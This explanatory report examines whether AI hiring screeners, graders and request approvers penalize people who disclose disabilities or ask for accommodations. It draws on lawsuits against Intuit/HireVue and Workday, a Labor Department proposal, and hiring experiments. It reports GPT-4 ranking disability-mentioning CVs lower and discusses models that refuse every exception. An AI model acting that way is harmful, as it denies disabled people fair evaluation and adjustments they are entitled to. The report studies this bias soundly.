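# Do AI decision systems penalize people who ask for exceptions or accommodations?

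## What counts as asking for an exception, and where AI systems decide

Employers, schools and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applications, score recorded interviews and essays, and sort the requests people send them. Some of those people need the usual procedure to change. An *accommodation* (in Britain, a reasonable adjustment) is a change to a process, job or course that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms, such as captions in a video interview for a deaf applicant. An *exception* is a departure from a stated rule for one case, such as accepting an essay late without penalty because the student's computer failed. Many accommodations are also exceptions, as when an employer lets a disabled worker stay on leave past the limit that applies to everybody else. Some exceptions, like the student's, have nothing to do with disability.

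There is little direct evidence on whether people who make such requests fare worse with AI systems than people who don't. Most of the relevant experiments either vary whether a candidate discloses a disability or count how often a model refuses to make an exception to a rule. No published study appears to vary only the request while keeping the person's disability the same.

### One applicant, three questions

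D.K. worked several tax seasons for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and applied for promotion to seasonal manager in spring 2024. She is Deaf and Pawnee, and speaks English with a deaf accent. Her account comes from the *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Public Justice (2025), which also represents D.K., announced on March 19, 2025, that the complaint had gone to Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law.

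D.K. alleges the following. Intuit invited her to a recorded interview on a platform from HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments. Applicants hear a question, get a set time to prepare, and record an answer. The invitation gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew from experience how to ask, and emailed a request for captions typed live by a trained person. Intuit replied that she could switch on subtitles in the HireVue software. She found no such option when she opened the interview, so she used her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. Intuit rejected her application in August. In September an email advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening." D.K. believed that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the email because of its return address and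 generic wording.

Intuit denies the allegations, and HireVue says the interview involved no AI-backed assessment, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. If HireVue is right, people judged the recording, and the remaining dispute is about captions and human judgment. D.K., writing on the ACLU of Oklahoma's site, faults the people who interpreted the results as well as the technology.

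The case raises three questions whose answers may differ. Did the employer grant the request? Did asking lower the applicant's marks on everything else? Would disclosing the same disability without making a request have had the same effect?

D.K. says Intuit did not grant her request but pointed her to a substitute, which was missing when she needed it. She does not allege that asking lowered her score, and nothing in the complaint suggests that her email ever reached the scoring software. Her case also can't show the effect of disclosure alone, because Intuit had known for years that she was deaf. She considered requesting a waiver of the whole HireVue interview but decided against it because she feared it would hurt her chances. Other disabled workers have reported the same fear. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a survey report from the American Foundation for the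 Blind, describes an earlier study by the foundation in which some participants held back requests until they had the job because they "feared denial or a negative reaction."

Some definitions follow from the three questions. The *status effect* is the change in a decision caused by knowing that a person has a disability, with no request made. The *request effect* is the change caused by the act of asking, with the person's status held fixed. Suppose a system scores the same application several times over, and write S(d, r) for its average score, where d is 1 if the application discloses a disability and 0 if it does not, and r is 1 if it contains a request and 0 if it does not. Then, for a disabled applicant:

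- status effect = S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)
- request effect = S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)

In a made-up example, the plain application scores 80, the one with a disclosure scores 75, and the one with both a disclosure and a request scores 74. The status effect is then −5 and the request effect is −1. A researcher who compared only the 80 with the 74 could easily attribute the whole six-point loss to the request. For the student with the broken computer, d stays at 0, so the request effect is S(0, 1) − S(0, 0).

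A *spillover penalty* is a lower score on something unrelated to the request, such as competence or essay quality. The term describes which score is lowered, while "status effect" and "request effect" describe why, so either effect can produce a spillover penalty. If a reviewer marked down D.K.'s knowledge of tax law because she had asked for captions, that would be both a spillover penalty and a request effect.

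Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), a worker can ask for an accommodation in plain English without mentioning the law, but has to connect the change to a medical condition. "I need six weeks off to get treatment for a back problem" counts as a request, while asking for a new chair because the old one is uncomfortable does not. A legally valid request therefore nearly always discloses something about the worker's health, so anyone who observes only real requests sees the effect of asking added to the effect of the worker's status.

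Much of what D.K. alleges is neither effect. Her lawyers' main theory is that speech recognition software, which turns recorded speech into text for another program to score, works badly on deaf speech. They cite a study in which several such systems got an average of half the words spoken by deaf and hard of hearing people wrong. Such errors lower a score even if the software has no information about the speaker's hearing and the speaker never asked for anything. Poor captions can also lower a score by causing the applicant to misunderstand a question and give a worse answer. That harm comes from the refusal of a request, but a fair-minded reviewer who never learned of the request would still give the lower mark.

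Shock and Silverman surveyed 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. About 42% had faced an automated interview or test, with no difference by disability. Among those who described one such test, 15% of the disabled candidates (21 people) reported trouble other than lack of time, compared with 5% of the others (3 people). One blind candidate closed their screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, because of a warning against having other applications open, and hired a friend to click the buttons. The groups were small and better educated than the public, and the survey relied on candidates' memories of how accessible the tests were. It included no direct question about whether they had received accommodations.

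In a newer complaint from October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria, a company whose Emotify test has applicants match faces to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. An autistic applicant could lose points on it without requesting an accommodation or disclosing their autism.

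### What US law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation to qualified applicants and employees. The only limit in the statute itself is *undue hardship*, meaning significant difficulty or expense for that particular employer. In its fact sheet *Job Applicants and the ADA*, the EEOC adds that an employer cannot refuse an accommodation just because it involves some expense or administrative burden. If one accommodation would cause undue hardship, the employer must still provide another that would not.

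The duty to accommodate has limits. An employer may choose among accommodations that work, may ask for reasonable documentation when the need is not obvious, and does not have to drop an essential part of the job or lower a production standard that applies to everyone.

The EEOC also says that an employer should not reject an applicant who meets the initial requirements because a request for accommodation in the application process leads it to speculate that it could not accommodate the person on the job. In the agency's example, which is close to D.K.'s situation, a deaf applicant asks for a sign language interpreter at the interview, and the employer cancels the interview because it assumes it would have to hire an interpreter full time. The cancellation is a request effect, as defined above, and the EEOC considers it illegal.

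The 2002 guidance predates AI hiring tools. The EEOC later issued guidance on the discriminatory effects of hiring algorithms but then deleted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The article also reports an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its results. The duty to accommodate does not rest on that theory.

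Most people associate discrimination law with identical treatment, where a decision-maker ignores the trait in question and applies one procedure to everybody. Disability accommodation instead requires the decision-maker to take the disability into account and change the procedure. In one of the EEOC's examples, a trucking company interviews every applicant on the second floor of a building with no elevator, so an applicant who uses a wheelchair cannot attend. The company must move that applicant's interview downstairs. Employers can still keep the standards a job requires. An employer hiring a proofreader, for example, can insist on a written test even for a dyslexic applicant, because the job consists of reading.

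Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, defends its hiring tools by saying they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits," in a statement carried by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If that is entirely true, such a tool would treat applicants identically but could still fail a person who needed the test in another form, because its input would not include that need. A system that receives requests so that it can act on them also has the information it would need to penalize them.

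### Screeners, graders and approvers

AI systems meet requests in three different roles, and a penalty would look different in each.

A *screener* decides, or helps decide, which applicants go forward. Workday, which says it has more than 11,500 organizations as customers, sells products that do this. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a court brief in which the company describes features that compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits an opening, and bring up past applicants for recruiters. Each customer switches these on and configures them. A request shouldn't affect the ranking, because it concerns how the employer should run the interview and not whether the applicant can do the work. Any change in the ranking after a request is therefore a spillover penalty (or an undeserved bonus). This can happen only if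 the request reaches the screener. A request written into a cover letter does, but one sent separately to the personnel department, as D.K.'s was, may not.

Workday is also the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over such tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, which is still undecided. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. On November 10 Workday opposed certification of the proposed classes and moved to break up a group of more than 15,000 age-discrimination claimants, with a hearing set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Workday denies the claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, trace the disability claim to one plaintiff's allegations. That claim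 concerns a person's disability status, which software might infer from a work history, so someone could suffer the alleged harm without asking for an exception or accommodation.

A *grader* scores a piece of work. In schools, the work is usually an essay or a short answer. D.K. alleges that in an earlier job at Intuit, software scored her phone calls with customers on how closely she followed the company's scripts, but misinterpreted her accent and reported departures from the script that she had not made. She also alleges that Intuit told her it could not measure this more accurately and moved her from phone calls to text chat. The natural test for a grader is whether it gives the same work a lower mark when a note about an extension or a disability comes with it.

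An *approver* decides whether to grant the request, or drafts that decision for a person to sign. The simplest measure here is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests for an exception that a decision-maker turns down. A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily involve prejudice. Even without prejudice, an approver that turned down every request would do most of its harm to the people who most need exceptions.

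### The Labor Department's plan

The US Labor Department, which enforces workplace law nationwide, is considering AI for a job very close to approving accommodation requests. In August 2026, Government Executive's *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* described an internal email about the department's own staff. Employees described a backlog of hundreds of requests, and a union president estimated that it included almost a thousand people. Some had waited a year or longer. Many of the requests came after the Trump administration ordered most federal employees back to the office, while the number of staff who handle such requests had fallen.

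Officials complained in the email that the office in charge must now "engage substantively with every request regardless of completeness or likely outcome." They cited four AI applications under review. AI could triage incoming requests by likely complexity and whether the documentation suffices, flag incomplete or inconsistent medical records, and message employees for missing information without staff involvement. It could also assess whether the requested accommodation would be effective for the documented limitation, or suggest equally effective alternatives. Officials wrote that staff would still make the decisions, including what to ask of the employee.

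Jodi Hershey, who used to handle accommodation requests at the Federal Emergency Management Agency and now runs a firm in the field, does not dismiss the idea of using AI for these requests. She has seen people wait a year for something they needed on their first day. But she objects to the reassurance that a human makes the final decision. If software has already sorted the case, flagged the documents and suggested an answer, she says, "the human is grading the algorithm's homework." She thinks real oversight requires that the reviewer can actually reach a different conclusion and that the employee knows a machine took part.

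Hershey worries most about triage by likely outcome, since the employees with the thinnest paperwork often have the least access to good health care. In the passages that Government Executive quotes, "likely outcome" appears in the complaint about current practice, while the proposal is to sort requests by complexity and documentation. The practical difference may be small. Staff are less likely to approve a request with weak documentation, so a queue sorted by documentation will largely be sorted by likely outcome too.

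The parts of the plan carry different risks under the EEOC's guidance. Promptly telling an employee which document is missing is close to what the EEOC already expects of employers. Suggesting alternatives is also lawful in principle, because the employer may choose between effective accommodations, though it should give primary consideration to the employee's preference. The queue is more troubling because a triage tool could deny requests through delay, leaving no recorded refusal to count. In one of the EEOC's examples, a supervisor never refuses a wheelchair user's request for a wider parking space but does nothing for two months, and the agency treats this as a denial.

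Government Executive had no comment from the Labor Department, and the plan is only a proposal, so there are no results to examine. In September, Heckman (2026), in *Labor's disability accommodation delays under scrutiny by House lawmakers*, reported that members of Congress blamed staff shortages for part of the delay. By October, the department was planning to review existing accommodations every year and might require new medical paperwork, according to Heckman (2026), in *Disability accommodations at Labor get extra scrutiny with annual reviews*. The reviews would add to the documents that people or software have to read.

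### How a language model is trained

Many of the newer systems in these roles run on language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in any given text. A penalty could enter such a model at several points.

In *pretraining*, developers run a huge amount of text through the program and adjust the numbers after each prediction to make the word that came next in the text more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently and picks up associations from what people have written, including about disabled workers and students who ask for more time. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, and if it is given a job application, it may continue with another one.

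Everything after that is *post-training*. In *instruction tuning*, developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with good answers until it responds to requests the way the examples do. If the examples show an assistant applying a policy to the letter, the model can learn to do the same. In *preference tuning*, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If these judges tend to prefer firm answers, or sympathetic ones, the model can become more likely to give them.

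*Reinforcement learning* scores a model's many attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score can come from checking the result, such as whether a customer service agent followed company rules, or from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Because of this second source, reinforcement learning and preference tuning overlap in practice.

To find out where a bias comes from, researchers can give the same test to a *matched pair*, which is a base model and the post-trained model made from it. If the base model already shows the penalty, post-training cannot be its only source.

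Not every deployed system has this history. The HireVue process that the ACLU describes uses speech recognition, then a language model, then a separate scoring program. Workday told the court that two companies built its three disputed features on different data. A result from a general-purpose chatbot may not apply to HireVue's process or Workday's features.

### How a correspondence experiment works

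Comparing real applicants cannot settle whether a decision-maker penalizes disability, because disabled and nondisabled applicants also differ in work history, the jobs they apply for, and much else that an outsider cannot see. A *correspondence experiment* removes those differences by using invented applicants. The researcher writes matched applications that differ in one detail, such as a sentence disclosing a disability, randomly assigns each employer a version, and counts the replies. With enough applications, random assignment evens out everything else, so any remaining gap in replies is the effect of that detail.

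Researchers often express the gap as a *discrimination ratio*, which is one group's rate of positive responses divided by the comparison group's. If 15% of applications with a disclosure get a positive reply and 20% of those without one do, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means a penalty. Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes it easier to average results across studies, and a penalty then appears as a negative number (here about −0.29). Experiments of this kind on human employers have generally found a penalty for disclosed disability.

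The method carries over well to AI. A human recruiter who received the same résumé twice would notice, but a model with no memory between sessions can score both versions thousands of times at little cost. The method's limits also carry over. It measures the effect of the exact words that changed, so if the added sentence both names a disability and asks for captions, the result combines the effects of the disclosure and the request, and repeating the test cannot separate them. The experiment also doesn't show why the two versions were treated differently. An employer might not reply because they expect lower productivity or because they dread the paperwork.

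### The views in dispute

Vendors such as Workday say their tools respond only to qualifications, which would make all of these effects zero. Another view is that disclosing a disability lowers a candidate's score, so AI screeners repeat what human employers do. A third is that models refuse exceptions to everyone, so people who ask do badly mainly because the system is rigid, not because they are disabled or because they asked.

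People who accept that there is a penalty disagree about its origin. Some trace it to prejudices in the text used for pretraining. Others think post-training creates or enlarges it, for instance by rewarding strict adherence to rules. Both could be right about different systems or different roles. For example, a system that screens applicants could pick up a bias against disabled applicants from its pretraining text, while one that approves requests could become strict through post-training.

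## How employers treat applicants who disclose a disability or ask for adjustments

Assessing a penalty in an AI screener requires knowing how human employers treat the same applicants. Correspondence experiments provide fairly good evidence about applicants who disclose a disability, but few studies cover those who ask for adjustments.

### Applications that disclose a disability

In *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015) ran the first American field experiment on how employers treat applicants who disclose a disability. In the summer of 2013 they answered 6,016 advertisements for accounting jobs with invented applications, one per employer. A computer rotated three versions of the cover letter, which mentioned no disability, a spinal cord injury, or Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. The trial's registry entry, also titled *The Disability Employment Puzzle*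 (2015), lists 2,052, 2,019 and 1,945 applications in these groups, in that order. Half the résumés described a novice just out of college, and half a certified accountant with six years of experience.

The researchers chose accounting jobs, spinal cord injury and Asperger's so that employers would have little reason to expect worse work from applicants with disabilities. Nearly everyone with a spinal cord injury uses a wheelchair, which barely affects desk work, and Asperger's may even help in accounting.

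Applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer interview invitations and other expressions of interest from employers (a discrimination ratio of 0.74), with little difference between the two disabilities. The gap appeared mainly among experienced applicants, so good qualifications did not protect them. It also appeared mainly in private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover, although state laws cover about half of them. Ameri and colleagues see this as a hint that the ADA restrains larger employers. But small companies also differ in other ways. Many have no personnel department, and any given expense is a bigger burden for them.

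The letters varied only in whether they disclosed a disability, so the 26% difference is an effect of disability status, not of asking for adjustments. But an employer who reads about a spinal cord injury may start thinking about ramps and desks, so the difference could include the expected cost of adjustments the applicant never requested.

In *Video Resumes and Job Search Outcomes*, Bellemare, Goussé and colleagues (2020) examined whether employers don't reply to wheelchair users because their buildings have steps. They sent 2,021 applications for secretary and receptionist jobs in Québec. Some disclosed the disability in the cover letter, with the sentence "Being a person in a wheelchair, I am accustomed to overcoming numerous challenges." Others linked to an 84-second video in which an actress recited the same script from either an office chair or a wheelchair. The camera pulled back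 to show the chair after 13 seconds in half of the videos and after 51 seconds in the rest.

Without a video, 45% of applications that disclosed no disability got a positive response, compared with 19.9% of those that mentioned a wheelchair in the cover letter, a ratio of 0.44. The published article, *Physical Disability and Labor Market Discrimination*, reports this as a drop of 25 percentage points. Adding a video raised the rates to 55.3% and 27.4%. Showing the wheelchair only in the video made no difference to callbacks, but about a third of the employers who received a video link never opened it and so never learned of the disability. The comparison between cover letters is therefore more reliable.

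The researchers checked 1,788 of the workplaces for steps, on Google Street View or in person. They counted a workplace as accessible if it had a ramp and, for offices above the ground floor, an elevator, and 57% met this standard. The penalty was practically the same at accessible and inaccessible workplaces, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points (standard error 4.4) in the online appendix by Bellemare and colleagues. A stricter count, which includes only interview invitations and adds the results of an earlier round of the experiment, gives a gap of 19.1 points at inaccessible workplaces and 13.8 at accessible ones. Steps may explain a little of the penalty, but even employers with accessible premises were less than half as likely to invite the wheelchair user.

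### Comparing and pooling the results

The size of a gap in percentage points depends heavily on how many applicants get replies. Québec had a severe labor shortage, and nearly half of the ordinary applications succeeded. Where only 20% succeed, a 25-point drop is impossible, however prejudiced the employers are. The discrimination ratio largely avoids this problem.

Suppose that in a slow job market, 200 of 1,000 applications that don't mention a disability get a positive reply, compared with 118 of 1,000 that disclose one. The ratio of the success rates is 0.59, and the gap is 8.2 percentage points. On average, applicants need five applications to get one positive reply if they don't disclose a disability, and about eight and a half if they do. In a busy market where half of applications without a disclosure succeed, the same ratio means a success rate of 29.5% after disclosure and a gap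 of 20.5 points. Disclosure reduces the chance of a positive reply by the same proportion in both markets, but comparing only the gaps would make employers in the busy market seem much more hostile to disabled applicants.

Researchers can average the logarithms of such results so that equal penalties and advantages cancel out. If the ratio is 0.5 in one study and 2 in another, the penalty in the first is proportionally equal to the advantage in the second, but the plain average is 1.25. The logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero, which converts back to a ratio of 1.

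The 0.59 in the example comes from a 2023 meta-analysis in which Lippens and colleagues pooled hiring experiments on many kinds of discrimination. They estimated that applicants with disabilities received 41% fewer callbacks than those without, as Antinyan, Burn and Jones (2024) note in *Productivity Signals and Disability-Related Hiring Discrimination*. That estimate is based on about a dozen disability experiments.

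*Disability discrimination in hiring*, a 2025 systematic review by Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, covers 69 experiments published between 1972 and January 2025, including surveys in which people rate imaginary candidates. The reviewers chose not to calculate an average because it would have reduced a very mixed set of conditions to "disabled vs. non-disabled." They found significant differences in callbacks, but their size varied with the applicant and the occupation, and researchers have studied some conditions much more than others.

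In the Québec data, the penalty for disclosing a disability varied widely by job. In the earlier round, employers invited 12.7% of nondisabled computer programmers to an interview and 11.9% of those who used a wheelchair, which is almost no penalty. For accounting clerks, the figures were 11.6% and 3.1%. The pooled 0.59 is an average over the jobs and disabilities that researchers chose to test, so it would be a poor benchmark for an AI system that screens programmers.

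### Applicants who ask for something

Some experiments that readers treat as tests of disclosure alone also include a request. Antinyan and colleagues sent applications to 4,004 British vacancies for accountants and financial accounts assistants between October 2022 and July 2023. In half of them, the applicant mentioned using a wheelchair and asked for "your reassurance that your building will be accessible to my needs" at any interview. Charities and business groups had advised the team that a real applicant would need to raise this. These applications got 15% fewer positive responses than the others, a figure that combines the effect of disclosing a disability with the effect of making a request.

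| Experiment | What the applicant's letter contained | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ameri and colleagues, United States | Spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome | 0.74 |
| Bellemare and colleagues, Québec | Wheelchair use, presented as a strength | 0.44 |
| Antinyan and colleagues, Britain | Wheelchair use and a request for an accessible building | 0.85 |

The letter with the request did best of the three, but this doesn't show that asking helps, because the experiments took place in different countries and years and involved different jobs. Antinyan and colleagues suspect that strong demand for staff softened their result. Nobody sent British employers a letter that mentioned the wheelchair without making the request, so the effect of asking is unknown.

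*Effects of Seeking Accommodation and Disability on Preemployment Evaluations* (Hazer and Bedell, 2000) describes a laboratory experiment in which students and human resources professionals rated hypothetical job applicants. A review about mental health problems at work, *Systematic review of beliefs, behaviours and influencing factors associated with disclosure* (Brohan, Henderson and colleagues, 2012), reports that raters found applicants who asked for different working hours significantly less suitable than applicants who did not. Raters also gave an applicant with depression lower marks than one with no known disability. The professionals were harsher on average than the students, so experiments that use only students may understate the problem. How much raters knew about the ADA, and what they thought of it, made no significant difference to their ratings.

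The lower rating for altered hours is a spillover penalty if the hours don't affect the quality of the work, and it is the closest finding in this literature to a request effect. But the evidence is thin. Brohan and colleagues don't report the size of the difference or break it down by disability. They also warn that ratings of invented candidates may not match how employers treat real ones, where a bad choice has consequences. Altered hours are also a special case among adjustments, because a rater could reasonably wonder whether the job can be done at other times.

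In *Anticipating Accommodation*, Shinall (2020) varied what the applicant needed. She recruited 8,070 American adults online, about 60% of whom had taken part in a hiring process. Each chose between two equally qualified finalists in two imaginary cases. If nothing distinguished the finalists, the choices should split about evenly.

In the first case, a wealth management firm was hiring a research analyst. Some participants read that one finalist would need two weeks of unpaid leave in six months for hip or knee surgery, followed by occasional time off, and had promised to make up the lost time from home. Only 31% chose this finalist over one who needed no time off. When the finalist was pregnant and needed the same leave for a cesarean section, 39% chose her. In the second case, a publisher was hiring a copy editor, and one finalist, because of their weight, asked whether the firm had large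 desk chairs. The firm already owned several. This finalist was chosen 47% of the time, a small but statistically significant disadvantage.

Shinall concludes that employers mind the cost of an accommodation more than the disability. The comparison supports her, but the two cases also differ in the job and the medical condition, which could explain some of the difference. In each case, the finalist who made a request also disclosed a health condition, while the rival disclosed none. The 31% therefore reflects the disclosure of surgery as well as the request for leave. Including a finalist who mentioned the surgery but had scheduled it for a holiday, and so needed no leave, would have shown how much of the loss came from the leave request.

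Public Health Post's *Disability Disclosure* summarizes a 2022 experiment by Ameri and Kurtzberg in which 1,917 adults with management experience saw or heard clips from a simulated job interview with a young woman. Depending on the version, she said at the start that she needed accommodations for chronic pain, said so at the end, or never mentioned it. In every version she also asked for either a little or a lot more pay than the employer had proposed. Participants rated her less employable when she raised the need for accommodations, whether early or late, and also when she asked for a lot more money.

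The pay request has nothing to do with disability, so the drop it caused suggests that evaluators dislike costly demands from anyone. Some of the penalty for requesting an accommodation may come from the same dislike. The experiment can't measure how much, because the woman never mentioned her pain without also saying she needed something.

Experts often advise applicants to wait for an offer before disclosing a disability, according to *The Participation of People with Disabilities in the Workplace* (Bonaccio, Connelly and colleagues, 2019). But managers can resent late disclosure, even at the end of the interview. Applicants who need captions or a ramp for the interview itself have to ask beforehand.

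### Requests from people who already have the job

Shinall's participants became more generous when she told them to imagine that the firm had hired the person. Even those who had avoided the finalist who asked for an accommodation were often willing to grant an employee leave or buy them a chair. She thinks this is because employers know an existing worker's value and needs but largely have to guess at those of an applicant.

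Real workplaces are less generous than that might suggest. Rodgers, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Disability, Job Satisfaction, and Workplace Accommodations*, surveyed employees of a large American university health system in 2023 and analyzed 993 responses. Of the disabled employees, 70% had at some point asked for a change to help them do their job, as had 56% of the others. About half of these requests failed at least in part:

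| Outcome of the request | Disabled employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fully granted | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Partly granted | 24.1% | 22.1% |
| Denied | 25.9% | 30.4% |

The differences between the two groups are not statistically significant. On this evidence, the employer often turned people down, but not because they were disabled. However, the survey defined requests broadly, and the most common kind was for a schedule change. Only a third of the disabled employees who made requests said they did so because of a health condition or disability, compared with 8% of the other employees who made requests. The figures are therefore little help in judging whether the employer treated medical requests differently from others, such as a parent asking to start work half an hour later.

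The survey results also cannot show a penalty for asking, which would appear in employees' appraisals, pay or promotions. Even with data on those, a survey could not compare the same employee with and without a request. People choose whether to ask, and those with sympathetic managers are probably more willing to. The survey would have missed anyone who left the company after being penalized for asking, and any applicant rejected for asking. The respondents were not a random sample, because they had followed a link in a newsletter sent to about 36,000 employees.

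Nondisabled employees who got every adjustment they asked for described their relations with their manager about as favorably as those who had never asked, while those who were refused described much worse relations. Managers may simply say yes to the people they already get along with, so this result doesn't show that asking is harmless when the request is granted.

### Dislike, doubts about productivity, or expected cost

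Economists distinguish two main reasons for discrimination in hiring. In *taste-based discrimination*, a theory that goes back to Gary Becker, an employer passes over a good worker because the employer, staff or customers dislike dealing with people from a particular group. In *statistical discrimination*, an employer with no such dislike relies on beliefs about the group's average productivity or cost because it lacks information about the individual. Those beliefs may be wrong. The expected cost of accommodation falls under statistical discrimination, but it should be considered separately because applicants who ask for an adjustment directly alert the employer to a possible expense.

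If employers mainly doubt that disabled people can do the work, better evidence of ability should shrink the penalty. An early French experiment described by Ameri and colleagues fits this explanation. Applicants without a disability were 3.2 times as likely to get a positive response as those with paraplegia among moderately qualified applicants, but 1.78 times as likely among highly qualified ones.

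Most later results suggest the opposite. In the American experiment, the gap was larger for experienced accountants than for novices. In Québec, a polished video left the gap about the same. Antinyan and colleagues designed their British experiment to test the idea, adding extra qualifications and technical skills to some résumés and the offer of a reference to others. For financial accounts assistants, the extra skills widened the gap, raising the callback rate by 12.6 percentage points for nondisabled applicants but only about 2 for wheelchair users.

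Antinyan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of taste-based discrimination. They also found that wheelchair users were at a disadvantage for assistant jobs only when the work involved teamwork, and for accountant jobs only when it involved contact with clients. Both patterns are what one would expect if employers feared how colleagues and customers would react, though the researchers acknowledge that traveling to clients could also be a practical obstacle.

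A certificate in accounting software shows that an applicant can use the software, but it doesn't address an employer's worries about absences, equipment or paperwork. If such qualifications fail to help disabled applicants, that is evidence against the explanation that employers doubt their skills, but little evidence against the explanation that employers expect accommodation to be costly. Antinyan and colleagues reply that Access to Work, a British government program, pays the direct costs. That helps only if employers know about the program and direct costs are what worries them.

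Shinall's participants rated the reasons for their choices. Those who called presence in the workplace important were 24 percentage points less likely to pick the finalist who needed leave for surgery, while those who called cost important were only about 8 points less likely. Concern about the preferences of customers and colleagues, which is usually a sign of taste-based discrimination, had no detectable link to rejecting that finalist. However, people may not admit to such motives, even in an anonymous survey.

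Accommodations usually cost employers little. Shinall cites interviews with employers in which 58% of accommodations cost nothing and the median expense for the rest was $500. Ameri and colleagues cite similar figures, along with research in which employers said that the benefits, such as keeping experienced staff, generally outweighed the costs. Yet in another survey they cite, most employers said that not knowing the cost was a challenge in hiring disabled people. Employers who fear a large bill are usually overestimating it. However, the figures somewhat understate the cost of the accommodations people request, because they cover only those that employers agreed to make, and employers probably refuse expensive ones more often.

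Better information might not be enough to change employers' behavior. In the desk chair case, participants knew the firm already had the chairs, but those who called cost important were still 13 points less likely to choose the finalist who had asked for one. Perhaps they took the request as a sign that more expensive ones would follow. Or perhaps they disliked the applicant's weight and cited cost because it sounded more acceptable.

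Shinall favors a legal limit on what an employer must spend, with public money covering the rest, so that employers would know the most they could have to pay. The earlier Québec round, which the same team reported in its first paper, *Physical Disability and Labor Market Discrimination*, tested something similar on a small scale. Half of the applicants who disclosed a disability added that the employer could get financial support for the full cost of adapting the workplace. This did not significantly increase callbacks. The later appendix estimates a gain of 6.5 percentage points with a standard error of 5.2, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive. Even a generous subsidy for adapting the workplace would not address the main worry of Shinall's participants, that the new employee might be absent.

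## The view that disclosure lowers a candidate's score: tests of AI hiring screeners

An applicant who asks for captions or a ramp usually reveals a disability by asking. If an AI screener gives lower scores to applicants who disclose a disability, then asking will lower their scores by at least as much, even if the request itself does no further harm. This is the best reason to expect a penalty for requests, but the experiments supporting it did not include any requests.

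When given only the fact that a candidate is disabled, some models write about the help the candidate will need. This strengthens the case that models penalize requests for accommodations, because a request would confirm an assumption that may already count against the candidate. A biased model could also do more damage than a prejudiced recruiter, because two employers that use the same model are likely to reject the same person, whereas someone rejected by one recruiter may find the next one fairer.

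### Awards that mention a disability

Research on this question started with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues took the CV of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made a second version with four extra entries: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel and membership of a student association. All four entries named the same disability, or simply "disability," and together they took up less than 7% of the CV.

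The researchers gave GPT-4 both versions and a real advertisement for a student research post at a large software company. They asked it to rank the two as an experienced hiring manager would and to list the pros and cons of each. They repeated every comparison ten times. In their view, an unbiased system should always prefer the longer CV, because it contained everything in the other one plus four accomplishments. They ran the same comparisons on a customized version of GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people.

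| Disability named in the extra entries | Longer CV ranked first, GPT-4 | Longer CV ranked first, customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

GPT-4's explanations often treated the extra entries as a distraction from research. One described a "narrow research focus" on AI for cerebral palsy, although the candidate's research was the same in every version. Another cited less evidence of leadership in the CV that mentioned autism, although that CV had one more leadership award than the plain one. Across all the explanations, the word "research" appeared 664 times in comments on the plain CV and 493 times in comments on the longer ones. There were 113 references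 to diversity, equity and inclusion in comments on the plain CV and 290 in comments on the longer ones. The word "commendable" appeared only in comments on the longer CVs, usually just before a criticism.

None of the explanations mentioned the cost of employing a disabled person, a common worry among employers. Glazko and colleagues suggest that people rarely put that worry in writing, so a model trained on text would seldom repeat it. If so, the explanations don't show everything a model has learned from employers.

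The customized version used an OpenAI feature that lets anyone adapt the chatbot with written instructions, without training the model further. The chatbot was instructed to be knowledgeable about disability justice and to support inclusive hiring. This greatly improved the results for deafness and for disability in general, the only two improvements that were statistically significant on their own. It did not improve the results for depression. The design also can't distinguish a fair system from one that favors disabled candidates, because both would rank the longer CV first.

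The experiment used one person's CV and one job, so the ten repetitions show how consistent GPT-4 was about this candidate, not how it would treat ten different people. The extra entries, which included a panel seat and membership in a student association, also signaled advocacy as well as disability, and many of the explanations were critical of advocacy. A deaf applicant who asked for captions would reveal the deafness without the advocacy, and might do better than the table suggests.

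### Answering yes, no or not at all

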